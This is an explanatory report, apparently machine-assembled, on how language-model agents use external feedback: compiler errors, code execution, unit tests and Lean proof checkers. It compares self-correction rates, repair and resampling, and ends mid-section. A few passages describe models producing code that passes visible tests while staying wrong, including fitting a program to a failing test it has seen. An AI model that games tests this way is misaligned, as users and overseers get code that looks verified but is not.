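# External feedback for language-model agents from code execution, image generators and simulated worlds

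## How an agent acts, reads the result and revises

A language-model agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing an action, reading the result and then choosing again. The action might be a program to run, a search query or a command to a character in a game. The result is *external feedback* when it comes from something other than the model's own judgement of its work. Compilers and interpreters provide this feedback for code. Image generators draw a scene the model has described, and simulated worlds such as the game Minecraft report what an action did.

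Suppose a user asks an agent for the average of a column of figures in a file. The model writes a short program that adds up the column and divides by the number of rows. The program crashes, and the Python interpreter prints an error message showing that line 4 tried to add a number to text. The model reads the message, looks through the file, finds "n/a" in row 212, and edits the program to skip such entries. The second run prints 41.7. The model wrote a better program the second time because its input now included the error message and the contents of row 212; its weights had not changed.

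### The loop and its notation

The model only writes text. Ordinary software called the *harness* runs the program and adds the result to the model's *context*, the text and images the model can read when it chooses its next step. An *action* is an instruction from the model to the harness, and an *observation* is what the harness returns, such as an error message, a value, a picture or a report on the state of a game. When the model is deciding which steps to take towards a goal, it is usually called the *planner*.

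Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, gave this pattern the form that most later work builds on. At step t the agent has the context

cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

where each o is an observation and each a an action. The model picks aₜ according to a policy π(aₜ | cₜ), meaning a probability for each possible action given everything in the context. The harness carries out the action and appends the pair:

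cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁)

The failed program stays in the model's context next to the error it caused, which lets the model repair it. Even so, agents sometimes repeat an action whose failure is in the context.

ReAct also lets the model write a *thought*, a passage of reasoning that does not affect anything outside the model and so produces no observation. The thought âₜ extends the context from cₜ to (cₜ, âₜ). It can help the model use evidence already in the context, but it adds no new evidence.

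Yao and colleagues tested ReAct on PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, with a few worked examples in the prompt. The model had three commands for searching Wikipedia, reading it and giving an answer. On Fever, a test of checking factual claims, ReAct scored 60.9%, compared with 56.3% for reasoning without access to Wikipedia. On HotpotQA, which needs facts from two or more articles, it scored slightly lower than reasoning alone, 27.4% to 29.4%. The researchers also labelled a sample of HotpotQA answers by hand. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures of reasoning alone and none of ReAct's. Of ReAct's failures, 47% were reasoning errors, including loops of repeated steps, and in 23% the search had returned nothing useful.

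*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) tested household tasks in a text game and attributed the gains from ReAct prompting to worked examples that closely resembled the task. It found no benefit from interleaving reasoning with action. This is a serious objection to the early prompting method, but it matters less for the loop of acting, reading the result and revising, because an agent that never sees the error message can only guess at what went wrong, however its prompt is written.

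### Internal and external feedback

*A Survey of Large Language Models* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2023, with a major update in March 2026) divides feedback into internal and external, the distinction this subject usually starts from. In its account of planning, a planner writes a plan, an executor carries it out, and the planner revises it using feedback from the environment. Feedback is internal if the language model supplies it, for instance by rating its own candidate plans, and external if it comes from tools or virtual worlds. Zhao and colleagues name three external sources: code interpreters, which give error messages; image models such as Stable Diffusion, which give "visual perception"; and Minecraft.

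*A Survey on the Feedback Mechanism of LLM-based AI Agents* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, IJCAI 2025) divides feedback into four classes. It keeps internal and external feedback and adds feedback from other agents and from humans. The external class has four branches: web knowledge, game interfaces, code interpreters and world models.

The two surveys agree about Minecraft but differ on other systems. Zhao and colleagues classify Generative Agents, a social simulation whose characters are language models, as external feedback because each character receives information from its surroundings and the other characters. Liu and colleagues list it as internal. They put MetaGPT, in which several agents write software together, under multi-agent feedback, although the agents revise their code using execution history and debugging logs, which Zhao and colleagues' older scheme would count as external.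 Liu and colleagues also list ReAct as internal, even though its observations come from Wikipedia. Reflexion, in which a model turns a simple success or failure signal into written advice for its next attempt, falls into both categories in Zhao and colleagues' survey. They describe the advice as internal feedback but also cite Reflexion as an example of external feedback from interpreter error messages.

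The surveys disagree because they classify whole systems, and most systems mix sources of feedback. It is clearer to classify each observation by what produced it. In the example of the averages, the interpreter's message is external feedback. If the model then writes "I should have checked the file first", that comment is internal feedback, even though the interpreter's message prompted it.

In this report, a *world model* is a model that predicts what an environment would look like or return after an action. Liu and colleagues use the term for a branch that includes robots reading their sensors. We don't count sensor readings as world-model output because they are not predictions.

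### What an observation can carry

The crash and its repair contain several kinds of information. The fact that the program failed is a *verdict*. "Line 4, a number plus a piece of text" is a *diagnosis*, because it locates and describes the fault. The contents of row 212 are a *state report*, which describes how things stand without judging them. A single observation often contains more than one of these.

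A fourth kind of feedback is a *prediction*. Before running anything, the agent could ask another model what the program would print, or ask an image generator to draw the room as it would look after a robot moved the chair. The answer may arrive in the same format as a real result, and the harness may paste it into the same place in the context. But unlike a verdict, a diagnosis or a state report, which can all come from a real execution, a prediction stands in for an execution that has not happened. If the predicting model is wrong about how chairs or programs behave, the observation will be wrong in the same way, and no real result will have exposed the error.

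(A verdict does not have to come from an execution either. A second language model can read the program and declare it correct. That is external feedback by the definition above, but it is still an opinion.)

A diagnosis can be specific without giving the answer. In *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026), a checker tests each claim it can extract from a model's mathematical reasoning while the model is still writing. When a claim fails, the controlling software stops the model, deletes everything after the faulty step, and appends a short correction. In one example, the correction states that the line above is wrong because its left side equals −0.193147 and its right side 0.140186. The model then continues from there and has to find the right derivation itself.

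The researchers phrase that correction as if the model had noticed the mistake on its own. Other evidence suggests that a model treats text differently depending on who appears to have written it. In *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), models flagged a false claim more readily when it was presented as someone else's work instead of their own. Telling the model to distrust itself helped less than this change did. Each setting had only 30 tasks, all ones on which a plain request to audit the work had already failed. Still, the result gives harness builders a reason to consider how an observation is labelled as well as what it contains.

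### When a round of revision helps

Revision can do harm. A model that looks again at a wrong answer may fix it, and a model that looks again at a right answer may talk itself out of it. Let p be the share of answers that are right before a round of revision. Let ECR, the error correction rate, be the share of wrong answers that the round puts right, and let EIR, the error introduction rate, be the share of right answers that it spoils. Accuracy afterwards is

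p′ = p(1 − EIR) + (1 − p)ECR

that is, the right answers that survive plus the wrong ones that the round fixed. Subtracting p leaves a change of (1 − p)ECR − p·EIR, which is positive only if

ECR / EIR > p / (1 − p)

Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (2026), proposed this as a rule for deciding whether to iterate. Reitich, in *Correction and Corruption* (2026), independently arrived at the same condition and stresses that the equation for p′ holds exactly for any before-and-after comparison on the same questions, whatever the model is doing internally.

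If a model is right 80% of the time, fixes 30% of its errors when it revises and spoils 5% of its right answers, its accuracy rises to 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.82. If it spoils 10% instead, its accuracy falls to 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. Revision leaves accuracy unchanged when the model spoils 7.5% of its right answers (an EIR of 7.5%).

The condition gets harder to meet as models improve. Reitich notes that p/(1 − p) is 3 at 75% accuracy and 19 at 95%. At 95%, a reviser that spoils more than one in 19 right answers lowers accuracy even if it fixes every error, because so few errors are left to fix.

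By the same equation, if both rates stayed constant over many rounds, accuracy would settle at ECR/(ECR + EIR), which is about 86% with the lower spoiling rate above and 75% with the higher one. Each round would move accuracy closer to that level, raising it if it started lower and lowering it if it started higher. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* gives a curve of this shape, Accₜ = Upp − αᵗ(Upp − Acc₀), where Acc₀ is the starting accuracy, Upp the level at which accuracy settles and α the factor by which the remaining gap shrinks each round. With constant rates, α is 1 − ECR − EIR. The paper reports that such curves closely match measured accuracy across a range of models and datasets.

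### Revision without outside help

The best-known evidence that models revise badly on their own comes from *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023). Huang, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 answer 200 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, then review its answers and answer again. Accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. When they used the correct answers to stop the loop as soon as the model was right, accuracy instead rose to 97.5%. They also showed that several earlier reports of successful self-correction had relied on correct answers in the same way. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* reached a similar conclusion about the wider literature, but added that large-scale fine-tuning can teach a model to correct itself.

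That qualification matters now because developers train reasoning models to write long passages of working, which often reconsider earlier steps. The 2023 result is partly out of date. Liu and Meng tested seven models on three datasets and found that repeated self-correction raised the accuracy of o3-mini by 3.4 points and of Claude Opus 4.6 by 0.6, and left o4-mini unchanged. GPT-5 was among the models that lost accuracy. An EIR below about 0.5% separated the models that kept or gained accuracy from those that lost it. Changing the prompt could bring a model below that threshold. An instruction to verify first cut GPT-4o-mini's EIR from 2% to zero and turned a loss of 6.2 points into a gain of 0.2.

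Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, ran a broader test with 29 open-weight models, some of them reasoning models. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, but for only 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on a test of causal inference. Two of Zhang's reasoning models show how much depends on the starting point. On GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B fixed 48.1% of its errors and spoiled 4.2% of its right answers, a ratio of about 11. Phi-4-reasoning-plus fixed 27 of 99 errors and spoiled 31 of 1,220 right answers, also a ratio of about 11. The first model began at 80% accuracy, where it needed a ratio of about 4, and gained 6.5 points. The second began at 92%, needed more than 12, and lost slightly. (Many of the Phi model's passages of reasoning hit a length limit before they were finished, so the figures may not hold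 for the model at full length.)

Part of the problem is that models too often flag correct reasoning as suspect. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) measured how often a model wrote "Wait" after reasoning passages with and without a planted error. Reinforcement learning raised the rate from 47.1% to 73.7% after faulty passages and from 19.9% to 25.4% after sound ones. This made the word a better signal of errors, but if one passage in twenty were faulty, false alarms would still outnumber true ones by more than six to one. A false alarm only wastes time if the model checks the step and keeps it, but it lowers accuracy if the model changes the step. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) likewise describes training methods that made models correct themselves often but left them less accurate than more selective ones.

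In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) found almost no benefit from unaided revision on a multiple-choice test of mathematical reasoning. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy moved from 94.8% to 95.3%, and they report the same pattern for two GPT-5 models. They argue that a model which sees only the question and its own answer has no new information, so it cannot become less uncertain about the truth. This seems too strong as a general principle, because the human crowdworkers in the same experiment had no new information either, and their average accuracy on that test rose from 83% to 88%. A second attempt can find something in the question that the first missed. The evidence does support the narrower claim that language models do this unreliably, and that the most accurate ones have the least room to improve.

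### What an outside verdict changes

A reliable check first lowers EIR. When an answer passes the check, the agent stops, so no later revision can make it wrong. With an EIR of zero, the model that starts at 80% accuracy and fixes 30% of its errors reaches 86% after one round, and revision can raise accuracy from any starting point below 100%.

In Reitich's reanalysis of the GPT-4 figures, 191 of 200 answers were right at first. After unaided revision only 183 were right, so the model must have spoiled at least 8 right answers, and possibly as many as 17. When the true answers were used to stop revision once an answer was right, the model spoiled none and corrected four of the nine errors, raising the total to 195. That is a decent correction rate, but most of the twelve-answer gap between the two procedures comes from preventing the model from changing right answers.

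Tao and colleagues told five models only whether their previous answer was correct, then asked for a revision. The models kept between 97% and 99.9% of their right answers but fixed only 17% to 41% of the wrong ones. Each question had four options, so ruling out the rejected one and guessing among the other three would fix 33%. Two of the five models did much worse than that.

True answers are not available in real use, and Huang and colleagues point out that nobody would need the model if they were. They recommend checks that an agent can run. Code execution is their leading example, because a test can show whether the code works and an error message can help explain what went wrong.

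External information can make a model's answers worse. Reitich gave Llama 3.2 worked solutions by another model, Mistral, to 500 arithmetic problems that Llama had already answered on its own. Llama's accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%, as the solutions led it to correct 32 answers and spoil 114. When the roles were reversed, Mistral's accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. The worked solutions did not test the model's own answers, and whether they helped depended on which model was better at arithmetic.

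When the feedback is a check and the agent revises only what the check rejects, *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) offers a way to split each rate into two factors. ECR is the share of wrong answers that the check catches, multiplied by the share of those that the model repairs. EIR is the share of right answers that the check rejects, multiplied by the share of those that the model then breaks. If a check catches 90% of errors and the model repairs half of those, ECR is 45%. If the check also rejects 2% of right answers and the model breaks half of those, EIR is 1%. A model that starts with 80% of its answers right then ends with about 88% right.

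Each factor can fail separately. When the check accepts a wrong result (a false pass), the share of errors caught falls and the agent stops on a wrong answer. The repair factor depends on what the model knows and what the observation contains. In the chemistry experiments, the model often did not know the relevant fact, such as the identity of an obscure compound. A check that flagged the error without supplying the reference value could then catch more mistakes without improving accuracy, because the model had no better answer to give.

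## Error messages from compilers, interpreters and proof checkers

Between attempts, a coding agent mostly reads the same compiler errors, crash reports and test output that programmers read. These messages vary a lot in how much they help with a repair. Some identify the faulty line and suggest a fix, while others point to the wrong line. A program that finishes but prints a wrong number produces no error message.

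### One program with four faults

The C program below should print the average of four numbers, which is 6.5.

```c
 1  #include <stdio.h>
 2
 3  int total(int *a, int n);
 4
 5  int main(void) {
 6      int a[4] = {3, 5, 8, 10};
 7      int n = 0
 8      printf("%d\n", total(a, 4) / n);
 9      return 0;
10  }
```

The parser, which checks that the text follows the grammar of C, rejects it first. The compiler gcc stops with this message:

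`avg.c:8:5: error: expected ',' or ';' before 'printf'`

If a C program is missing a semicolon at the end of line 7, the parser can detect the error only when it reaches the next token, on line 8, so the error message gives line 8. A model familiar with C compilers will check line 7, but one that takes the reported location literally may rewrite the `printf` call on line 8.

Once the semicolon is in place, the linker, which joins compiled pieces into one program, reports an undefined reference to `total`. Line 3 declares this function, but nobody has written its body. The message identifies the missing function but doesn't include a fix. The model could write the function or link a library that already contains it, and in a large project only one of these may be right. *Library-Aware Doubles and Iterative Repair for Large Language Model-Generated Unit Tests* (Bach, Razafindranto and colleagues,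 2026) describes this problem in firmware from the chip maker AMD, where a model that writes its own copy of an existing function can cause a new error about duplicate symbols. The paper's system therefore supplied existing helper libraries and a list of symbols not to redefine, along with the build messages. It produced tests that compiled for 73 of 76 functions.

Once `total` has a body, the program builds and then crashes. Linux prints "Floating point exception (core dumped)", although the program contains no floating-point numbers. The cause is an integer division by `n`, which is zero, and the message gives no line number. Python would have reported a `ZeroDivisionError` and the line where it happened, so how hard a fault is to find can depend on the language.

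After the model sets `n` to 4, the program prints 6 and exits normally. The answer is wrong because C drops the remainder when dividing two integers. This breaks no rule of the language, so neither the compiler nor the operating system reports an error. Only a check that already contains the right answer, such as a unit test, can catch the mistake.

Compilers for stricter languages catch some of these faults before the program runs. *Generative Compilation* (Mündler-Sasahara, Venev et al., 2026) gives an example in Rust, whose compiler tracks which parts of a program may read or change each piece of memory. A model wrote a function that kept a reference to a message's header, deleted the header, and then read the reference. The compiler rejected the function because the deletion changed the text while the reference was still in use. The model fixed it by copying the header before deleting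 it. A C compiler would accept an equivalent program, which would then read whatever bytes had moved into the header's place.

Rust's error messages can also mislead. The error "does not live long enough" describes a conflict between several lines, and more than one edit would remove it. According to *AdaTrans* (2026), a system for translating C into Rust, such raw messages lack the wider program context and lead models to make local patches that often conflict with one another. The system looks up a repair strategy for each compiler error code and gives it to the model along with the message.

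### The repair loop

The simplest way to use these messages is a short algorithm. Let p be the task, M the model, cᵢ the program after i repairs and eᵢ the error cᵢ produces.

1. Ask the model for a first program, c₀ = M(p).
2. Compile or run the current program.
3. If the tool accepts it, stop and return the program.
4. Otherwise ask for a new version, giving the model the task, the failed program and the error: cᵢ₊₁ = M(p, cᵢ, eᵢ).
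5. Return to step 2, or stop if the loop has reached its limit on attempts.

The verdict determines whether the loop continues, and the diagnosis is meant to improve the next program. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues define a compiler as a function that takes a text and returns a pair (ok, err). The verdict, ok, is true or false, and the diagnosis, err, is an explanation that is empty when ok is true.

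Chen and colleagues made the loop well known with Self-Debugging (2023). As Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, summarises it, they tried several kinds of feedback, including plain error messages, records of unit tests, and the model's explanation of its own code. (The last of these is internal feedback.)

Current coding agents read files, search the project, edit code and decide for themselves which commands to run and when. In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined 7,745 public records of agents fixing bugs in real software projects and found an average of 8.8 test runs per task. Averages for individual combinations of agent and model ranged from 2.0 to 18.7. Test runs late in a session passed more often than early ones, as one would expect if agents first reproduce a bug and later confirm the fix.

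### What access to a compiler changes

In *From LLMs to Agents in Programming*, Kjellberg, Staron and Fotrousi (2026) isolated the effect of a compiler more cleanly than most studies. They gave 16 models, from 135 million to 70 billion parameters, 699 programming tasks to solve in C. In the baseline, each model wrote one program per task. In the agent version, a harness compiled the program with gcc and returned any errors to the model, for up to five rounds.

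The share of programs that compiled rose for every model, by between 5.3 and 79.4 percentage points. Llama 3.3, the largest model, went from 92.0% to 99.9%, failing on only one task. A version of Qwen 3 with 4 billion parameters improved the most, from 18.0% to 97.4%. Most of the benefit came in the early rounds, and for all but the two smallest models, at least 92% of the programs that ever compiled had done so by the third round.

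Much of Qwen's gain may have come from clearer formatting instructions, and little from debugging. The first prompt specified code with no description, while the repair prompt specified code in a marked block, which the harness used to separate code from other text. Qwen's second attempts also differed from its first by an average of 338 lines, far more than a repair to a short program should need.

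The pattern of errors is more informative. On the tasks where the compiler helped most, undefined references fell by 87% and syntax errors by 75%. Cases where the model had written in another language, usually Python, fell by only 44%. Kjellberg and colleagues attribute the difference to the messages. An undefined reference comes with the name of the missing function, and a syntax error comes with a line number. When gcc reads a Python program it reports syntax errors, and the model has to infer that the whole file is in the wrong language. (Because the researchers chose these tasks for their large improvement, the percentages probably overstate the effect on an average task.)

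The experiment measured whether programs compiled and how closely they resembled a reference solution, but not whether they worked. Similarity to the reference hardly changed for most models. The researchers also judged by hand the programs that all 16 models wrote for three of the tasks. Of those 48 programs, outright failures fell from 26 to 14, but correct programs rose only from 12 to 16. Most of the programs that no longer failed outright were only partly correct, like the averaging program that prints 6.

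Generative Compilation offers better evidence that compiler messages can improve correctness as well. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues argue that the ordinary loop delivers its messages too late. An early mistake influences everything the model writes afterwards, and the compiler then reports many errors at once. Their system checks a program while the model is still writing it. A component called a *sealor* completes the unfinished program with placeholders that are valid wherever a value could stand, and the ordinary Rust compiler checks the result. If it finds an error, the system translates the message back to the unfinished program and shows it to the model. In the header example, the warning arrives four and a half lines sooner.

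In one study, seven models translated C projects into Rust and wrote code for recently changed libraries. For most combinations of model and task, giving the model error messages while it was still writing a file led to fewer compiler errors and better functional correctness than giving them after the file was finished.

For simple mistakes, a capable model may hardly need the error message. *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (2026) broke Java programs so that they no longer compiled, mostly by introducing syntax errors. On the first try, models repaired 94% of them with the compiler's messages and 92% with what the study calls "simple feedback".

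### How precisely a message locates a fault

Adnan and Kuhn (2026), in *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures*, use information theory to explain why crashes are easier to repair than wrong answers. Suppose a program has n lines and exactly one, L, is faulty. If every line is equally likely, the uncertainty about L is

H(L) = log₂ n

measured in bits, so a 32-line program has 5 bits of uncertainty. The value of an observation o for finding the fault is the amount by which it reduces this uncertainty:

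I(L; o) = H(L) − H(L | o)

A message that reliably identifies the right line removes all 5 bits. A pass or fail result alone can remove at most one bit, and in practice removes much less when the model tries edits one at a time. If exactly one of 1,000 equally likely edits is correct, a single trial yields about 0.011 bits on average, of the roughly 10 the model needs.

An observation can carry no more about the fault than whatever produced it. The location of the fault determines the trace τ, the full record of what every variable held as the program ran. The trace determines the returned value y, and y determines the verdict b. Each step can lose information about L but cannot add any:

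I(L; b) ≤ I(L; y) ≤ I(L; τ)

In the averaging program, the output 6 could come from integer division, a wrong number in the array or a mistake in `total`. The trace would show a total of 26, a count of 4 and a result of 6, which leaves only the division. A crash usually happens close to the fault, while most of this information is still available. A wrong answer is detected only at the output, and the failure report gives the line of the test that compared the output with the expected value, wherever the fault was.

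Wrong answers tend to remain after repair more often than syntax errors or undefined names. Adnan and Kuhn let four Qwen2.5 models make up to five repairs per task. Wrong answers made up 79% of the remaining failures on BigCodeBench (practical programming tasks), 93% on LiveCodeBench (competition problems) and 100% on HumanEval (short Python functions). In Arimbur's tests on HumanEval, seven models repaired about 77% of undefined-name errors and 66% of syntax errors, but only 45% of wrong answers.

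Adnan and Kuhn then gave the models the failed program with the values from the trace written beside each line. Without a trace, a model has to work out those values itself, and if it gets each step right 98% of the time, it has only a 36% chance of following 50 steps without a mistake.

But the inequality limits only what a trace could reveal, and a model may not be able to use all of that information. When shown the trace of one failing test, the model solved 299 of the 1,014 BigCodeBench tasks that ordinary repair had left unsolved, but it solved only 261 when shown the traces of every failing test. On LiveCodeBench, traces barely helped, even for tests whose inputs were visible to the model. Models often fail competition problems because they chose the wrong algorithm, and the trace of a wrong algorithm can look orderly.

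### Repair or a fresh attempt

Extra turns look very valuable when compared with a single attempt. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) built MINT, a benchmark of 586 reasoning, coding and household tasks in which a model may run Python programs before it answers. They tested 20 models with limits of one to five turns, and a model with only one turn had to answer immediately. Each extra turn added 1 to 8 percentage points to the success rate. GPT-3.5 rose from 2.7% with one turn to 36.2% with five, and Claude 2 rose from 26.4% to 39.9%.

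The slope for GPT-3.5 is partly an artefact, because Wang and colleagues had removed every task the model could finish within two turns. Besides providing error messages, an extra turn in MINT also let the model use Python as a calculator or submit a second answer after being told its first was wrong.

Sun, Cai and Kok (2026), in *Talk Less, Verify More*, compared two sources of feedback over the same number of rounds. CodeLlama-7B, an old and small model, revised its programs for up to ten rounds using either GPT-3.5's judgement or the results of running the code. Running the code raised accuracy from 29% to 41% on school maths problems. The gains were smaller on two sets of database questions, from 44.3% to 46.5% and from 10.3% to 15.0%. A database query can run without error and still answer a different question from the one the user asked.

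Repair may not be the best use of extra attempts. A model that solves a task 30% of the time will solve it at least once in five independent tries 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). If a test can identify the correct program, the harness can request new programs until one passes. This method, called *resampling*, uses the same pass/fail results as repair but ignores the diagnosis. Comparing the two methods at equal compute therefore measures the benefit of the diagnosis minus any harm from showing the model its failed program.

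Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, compared repairing failed programs with sampling new ones, counting every initial program and repair towards the budget. On APPS, a set of programming challenges, GPT-4's pass rate was 1.05 times that of resampling when it wrote ten initial programs and repaired each failure once. When it wrote two and repaired each failure ten times, its pass rate was 0.97 times that of resampling. Starting with a more varied set of programs helped more than repairing the same ones repeatedly.

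They also found that GPT-4's weakness in repair lay more in diagnosing failures than in coding. In their system, the model first explained the failure in words and then used the explanation to write the repair. With GPT-4's own explanations, 33.3% of the repaired programs passed. With explanations from human programmers, 52.6% did.

Newer models have improved on this, though not uniformly. Arimbur compared one attempt and up to four repairs with five fresh programs on HumanEval. Llama 3.1 8B did better with fresh programs, 79.9% to 76.8%. Llama 3.3 70B did better with repair, 93.3% to 90.9%, and so did Llama 4 Scout, 89.6% to 86.0%. Qwen3 32B tied at 92.7%. Repair always took the model's most likely output, while the fresh programs were generated with random variation, so gaps of a few points are hard to attribute to the error messages.

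Arimbur also reports that repair used 11% to 54% fewer tokens than resampling. This seems to be mainly because repair stopped as soon as a program passed, while resampling drew all five programs for every problem. A harness with the same tests could stop resampling early too.

In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) gave small Qwen2.5-Coder models up to eight retries on 378 short Python tasks, with every method stopping on success. Borrowing the idea of a placebo from medicine, Verma included the real test output in some retries and only a notice that the program was wrong in others. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

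| What the model saw on each retry | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retries | 56.6 | 59.8 | 70.9 |
| The task alone | 74.9 | 77.8 | 82.0 |
| The task, the failed program and a bare failure notice | 68.8 | 70.9 | 80.2 |
| The task, the failed program and the test output | 68.8 | 73.5 | 81.0 |
| The same, with an instruction to diagnose the fault first | 68.8 | 74.3 | 82.8 |

For the smallest model, repair with test output scored 12.2 points higher than a single attempt but 6.1 points lower than resampling. The test output made no statistically significant difference compared with the bare notice at any model size. Resampling was also the cheapest method for all three models. Verma found that the models often returned almost the same program when they could see the old one, which is one reason a failed attempt in the context can do harm.

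On BigCodeBench, Adnan and Kuhn's traces repaired 299 tasks, compared with 227 for resampling with the same number of model calls. The lead was widest for the largest model (58 tasks to 34) and narrowest for the smallest (93 to 84). On LiveCodeBench, resampling repaired 29 tasks and traces repaired 22, a difference small enough to be chance. Together with Arimbur's results, this suggests that a diagnosis becomes more useful as models improve, when the fault is a slip in the code and the observation shows where it is. When the model has misunderstood the problem, starting again is often better.

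These comparisons leave out the strongest coding agents. Lin and colleagues tested two of them, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2, but they studied a different question, how much worse the agents do when they cannot run the project's code at all. On 200 bugs from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, banning execution lowered the average success rate by 1.25 points, which was not statistically significant, and cut Claude Code's token use by more than half. Between 54% and 66% of the tasks took a single edit whether or not the agent could run anything, so there was often no error message to learn from.

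These results don't show that agents can do without execution. Each comparison covered only 100 bugs, too few to rule out a benefit of several percentage points. The bugs are also public, so a model may have seen the official fixes in training and not need to test its own. Lin and colleagues checked for this with an older open model, which solved 10% of the bugs with or without execution, but that is weak evidence about an agent that solves 70%. Another drawback of feedback is that test output can fill up a model's context, which is why the older model solved the most bugs when it was allowed only one test run.

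### Proof checkers

A proof checker rules out the last kind of error in the averaging example, where a program passes every check and still gives the wrong answer. Lean, the checker that most recent AI work on mathematics uses, is a programming language in which a theorem is a type and a proof is a program of that type, so checking a proof is a form of type checking. If Lean accepts a complete proof, the theorem follows from the axioms, and there is no further output to test. This makes resampling and repair safer, because a wrong proof cannot be accepted just because the tests were weak.

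This guarantee covers the theorem as somebody wrote it in Lean. Lean will happily prove that (3 + 5 + 8 + 10) / 4 = 6, because it reads bare numbers as natural numbers by default and rounds their division down. A person who meant the ordinary average has stated the wrong theorem, and the checker has no way to know. (A harness also has to reject proofs that contain `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing step, which draws only a warning.)

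Lean's messages are also unusually informative. A proof usually consists of *tactics*, instructions that break the statement into simpler goals. When a proof is incomplete, Lean reports "unsolved goals" and prints the facts available at that point and the statement that remains to be proved. *Compile to Compress* (2026) notes that such messages lose much of the mathematical context but often preserve the structure of the failure. Proofs that look different but fail with the same message often need similar repairs, so a model can learn strategies that carry over from one theorem to another. *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback* (2026) provides 260,000 examples for this training, each pairing a faulty proof, its messages and its remaining goals with a corrected version.

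*Goedel-Prover-V2* (2025) tested a model trained to write Lean proofs, letting it revise each proof up to five times, with and without the error messages. Removing the messages significantly lowered performance on MiniF2F, a set of competition-level problems. With messages and revision, the model solved 92.7% of the problems in 32 attempts, compared with 92.2% in 8,192 attempts without revision. Each of the 32 attempts could include five revisions, for a total of up to 192 proofs, which is still about 43 times fewer than 8,192. This ratio probably overstates the benefit of revision, because a model that only resamples needs a huge number of extra attempts to solve each further problem as it nears its ceiling. Still, the benefit is much clearer than what Verma found for test output. The difference fits Adnan and Kuhn's account, since a Lean message shows where a proof broke and what was missing,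 while a failed test shows only that the final value was wrong.

Better messages can help an agent recover from mistakes without necessarily preventing them. *ShannonProver* (2026), a system for proofs about cryptography, compared an agent that saw the checker's raw output with one that saw a processed description of the state of the proof. The two made errors at similar rates, and on one kind of lemma the agent with the processed description made more, but it used far less of its budget recovering from them.

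Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues used Lean to check the theory behind their compiler. For Featherweight Rust, a small model of Rust, they proved that their sealor never causes an unfinished program to be rejected if some continuation could still make it valid. While writing the proof in Lean, they also had to correct several errors in the existing mathematical description of Featherweight Rust. For full Rust they give informal arguments, because no formal description is certain to match the actual compiler's behavior.

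## Tests as a verdict and as a training reward

Few programs come with a formal proof of correctness, so agents and their developers rely on tests. A *unit test* runs one small piece of a program, usually a single function, on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected value. A *visible test* is one whose code or results enter the model's context while it works. A *hidden test* stays out of that context and runs only after the agent has finished.

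Suppose a user asks for a function that returns the median of a list of numbers: the middle value once the numbers are in order, or the mean of the middle two if their count is even. A model writes this:

```python
def median(values):
    return values[len(values) // 2]
```

The visible tests are:

```python
assert median([5]) == 5
assert median([1, 2, 3]) == 2
```

Both pass, although the function never sorts the list and ignores the rule for even counts. A hidden test on `[3, 1, 2]` would fail because the function returns 1 instead of 2. Another on `[1, 2, 3, 4]` would fail because it returns 3 instead of 2.5. The repair loop stops as soon as the visible tests pass, so it can't find either fault. If a developer makes the `[3, 1, 2]` test visible, the model will receive the failure, add sorting and pass again, but the other fault will remain.

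### How much a pass is worth

The damage from false passes depends on how hard the task is. Suppose each attempt is right with probability p, right attempts always pass, and wrong ones pass with probability f. An attempt is then right and accepted with probability p, wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)f, and otherwise rejected. Among accepted answers, the share that is right is

p / (p + (1 − p)f)

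After a rejection the agent tries again with the same probabilities, so the share stays the same however many attempts the harness allows.

If tests catch nine wrong programs in ten, the share of wrong programs that pass, f, is 0.1. When the model solves a task 30% of the time, 0.3/0.37, or 81%, of accepted programs are right. When it solves a task 5% of the time, 0.05/0.145, or 34%, are right. A pass is therefore weaker evidence that a program is right when the task is harder. For 90% of accepted programs to be right, f must be no higher than 4.8% on the easier task and 0.6% on the harder one.

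Extra attempts mainly make the agent more likely to return something. On the harder task, a single attempt passes 14.5% of the time. With up to 20 attempts, the agent ends with an accepted program in 96% of runs, but the program is wrong in 63% of all runs and right in only 33%.

In practice, a pass after many failures is less trustworthy than a pass on the first try, because repeated failure suggests that the task is hard. In a hypothetical even mix of the two tasks above, 68% of the programs accepted on the first attempt are right. After five rejections, 82% of the remaining tasks are hard, and only 51% of the programs accepted on the sixth attempt are right.

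Repair can also raise f itself, because a model that has seen a failing test can write a program that passes that test but is still wrong. A model working from the task description alone would do this only by accident.

### Faults outside the visible tests

*Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 31 Python tasks in which a careless solution leaves a security hole. Each program had to do its job and resist attack. The researchers divided the tests by type of behavior or attack, so that the hidden tests did not just repeat the visible ones with different numbers. Four Qwen models and one DeepSeek model together wrote 465 programs under each main condition.

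We can calculate f from the published counts. In this table, a program is correct if it passes both the visible and hidden tests.
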